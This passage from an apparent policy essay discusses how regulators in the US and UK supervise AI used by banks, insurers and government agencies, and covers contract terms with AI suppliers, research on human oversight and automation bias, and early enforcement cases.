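The advantage of the traditional approach is that someone who understands how a formula works can predict what it will do with an unusual applicant. Tests from outside may miss a failure that only occurs with inputs nobody tried. That is a good reason to limit what a language model's output can do, for example by requiring approval for large payments.

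### What bank supervisors ask about language models

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from October. It suggests that a bank could use stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

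Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative levels of risk, from tools that people fully control to autonomous systems with a large effect on customers or finances. No level comes with a fixed set of controls. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still prepare answers to the questions they know their examiners may ask.

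The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. As with most such statements, a reader can't tell how much that person checked.

Other American supervisors are asking similar questions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators has published questions and risk levels for their examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so this guidance could apply to far more banks than the OCC's framework. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say federal regulators are asking banks how they limit, track and shut down AI agents.

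In Britain, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA is not proposing new rules and expects firms to apply existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the publication covers AI embedded in another system, so a firm is also responsible for a model built into its help-desk software.

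In an example of good practice, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. This was a sensible test, but it would not have caught a wrong deadline, because a wrong deadline can still be clearly worded. In an example of poor practice, some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, there was no clear route for raising them or for challenging decisions.

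The Paypers (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who may need a human adviser. But the FCA warned firms not to rely too heavily on language models to spot such signs without testing them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). In a trial at the insurer Hollard, for example, the model's summaries failed to pick up customers' feelings.

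### American government agencies and Colorado

The US government also has rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. A tool that helps an official draft an internal memo would not normally count.

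The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data has to test the system some other way, for instance by sending it questions and examining the answers. Agencies can test language models this way today, without an explanation of how the models work.

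Colorado tried to go further and regulate private deployers. Under the AI Act it passed in 2024, a company that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or insurance would have had to assess the system's impact every year, let people appeal against decisions, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The governor asked for changes on the day he signed it, and in August 2025 legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it. The 2024 text therefore may not reflect what companies in Colorado have to do now.

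### What a contract can add

A deployer can ask its supplier for more information and protection than the law requires. According to Lewis Silkin, British financial firms increasingly focus on contract terms about model updates, audit rights, transparency and liability.

| Term | What an insurer gains | What it can't rely on the term to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Time to compare the old and new versions | Show whether its letters got worse |
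| Disclosure of limitations | A list of known failures to test for | Show how often they occur in its letters |
| Audit rights | Access to the supplier's records and test results | Provide somebody who can interpret them |
| Liability | Compensation for some losses | Cover losses above a cap |

Sixty days' notice of a version change would give the invented insurer plenty of time to check the new version, but a message the night before would be almost useless. To detect a doubling of its error rate, the insurer needs to read about 750 letters from each version. At four minutes a letter, reading both sets takes 100 hours, which three handlers working full time could finish within a week.

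Terms are also more useful if the insurer can test whether the supplier has kept them. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to specify what data an agent may use, what it may do and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. A contract could allow a customer service agent to book appointments but not issue refunds. If the logs show a refund, the supplier has broken the contract, even if the customer deserved the money. A promise of "high-quality responses" would be much harder to enforce.

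Liability terms often protect deployers less than they seem to. Suppliers of online software commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the insurer pays 5p per letter, or £6,000 a year, and an update to the model doubles the error rate from 3% to 6%. If nobody notices for two months, the update adds 600 errors across 20,000 letters. At £150 each, those errors cost £90,000. Even if the insurer could prove that the supplier had broken the contract, it could recover only £6,000 and would bear the other £84,000 itself.

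A bank that spends millions with a provider may negotiate a higher cap, but an insurer that spends £6,000 will probably have to accept the standard terms. The insurer can't easily threaten to leave either, because the market is concentrated. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' relationships with such providers, and that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving. The insurer can cheaply improve its position by running last month's claims through a rival model to see whether switching is realistic.

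Small buyers could also benefit from contract terms drafted by others. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Britain can directly supervise suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any. That regime is meant to prevent disruption, not to improve the accuracy of letters.

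The deployer remains responsible to its customers, whatever its contract with the supplier contains. Legal 500 summarises guidance that Britain's competition regulator updated in October 2026, under which a business is still responsible for what an AI agent does when another company supplies the agent. This is fair to customers, who didn't choose the supplier, but a small firm may have to answer for a model it can't inspect, supplied on terms it can't negotiate.

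### Does it help to require human oversight?

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, thinks laws put individual employees in much the same position. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about faulty systems and shifting the blame from the agencies and vendors that chose them to the staff who operate them.

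For example, a claims handler might have to approve 100 letters a day. If a letter wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer can point to the handler's name on the approval, even though the insurer chose the model, set the target and decided that the handler would see only a summary of the file.

The experiments on checking partly support Green. Physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in one study, and in another they often abandoned a correct answer when an AI gave a wrong one. But pathologists who could examine the tissue themselves rarely adopted a program's mistakes. People seem able to oversee some systems when they have an independent source and enough time, so a law could require those conditions as well as a human overseer. The duty in Article 26 to give overseers "support" might come to include those conditions if regulators and courts interpret it broadly.

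Oversight can also correct errors after they have affected someone. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer needs somebody with the power to reverse the decision. That person doesn't have to be good at spotting errors, because the customer has already pointed one out.

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to object. An insurer could gather this evidence by running a trial with planted errors before launch. One objection is that small organisations can't afford this kind of research, and that delay also does harm because people working without AI make mistakes too. This objection is stronger against a long academic study than against a week's trial with 100 letters.

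Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His proposals include having groups make decisions and limiting how long overseers serve. But in a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), students working together in pairs did no better than students working alone at avoiding errors caused by automation. The AI Act's rule on remote identification requires two people to confirm a match separately, which may work better because neither can simply defer to the other.

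### Training and accountability

The AI Act relies heavily on training people, which seems to help only partly. The Pakistani physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. In the flight simulation, teaching participants about automation bias reduced how often they followed bad advice, but not how often they missed a problem because the system hadn't warned them.

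The kind of training probably matters more than the number of hours. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated assistant. Some students were only told that the assistant could be wrong, while others saw it give a wrong diagnosis during training. The second group checked the assistant's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A course that only warns claims handlers about automation bias may therefore improve their checking less than an afternoon spent on real letters with hidden errors. The students were not professionals, and the assistant was far simpler than a language model, so the effect is worth testing with claims handlers.

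Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An insurer that holds handlers accountable only for the number of letters they approve shouldn't expect the same benefit. Some lawyers still file invented cases even though they are accountable for accuracy.

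It is less clear whether naming a senior manager as responsible reduces errors. A director won't read the letters but can pay for somebody to test them, and may be more willing to if a regulator could later ask why nobody did. In the 2026 survey of British financial firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards and 84% had a central forum for AI or model risk, according to Lewis Silkin. But ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common than checks before deployment. This suggests that formal responsibility more reliably leads firms to write policies and approve systems than to measure what the systems do afterwards.

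### Enforcement so far

It is too early to judge most of these rules by their enforcement. The EU's high-risk duties have not started, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The new American guidance for banks is not enforceable, and the FCA has offered examples rather than rules.

Authorities have instead used older laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Her office alleged that the company had failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on some groups of borrowers. The settlement required the company to set up a system for overseeing its models and to report on it. The same consumer and lending laws apply to a lender that uses a language model, though this case did not concern one.

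Deployers can benefit when authorities pursue a supplier, as a case in Texas shows. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but in September 2024 it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

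A hospital would have struggled to check the original claim on its own. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, its staff would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. But the hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had read.
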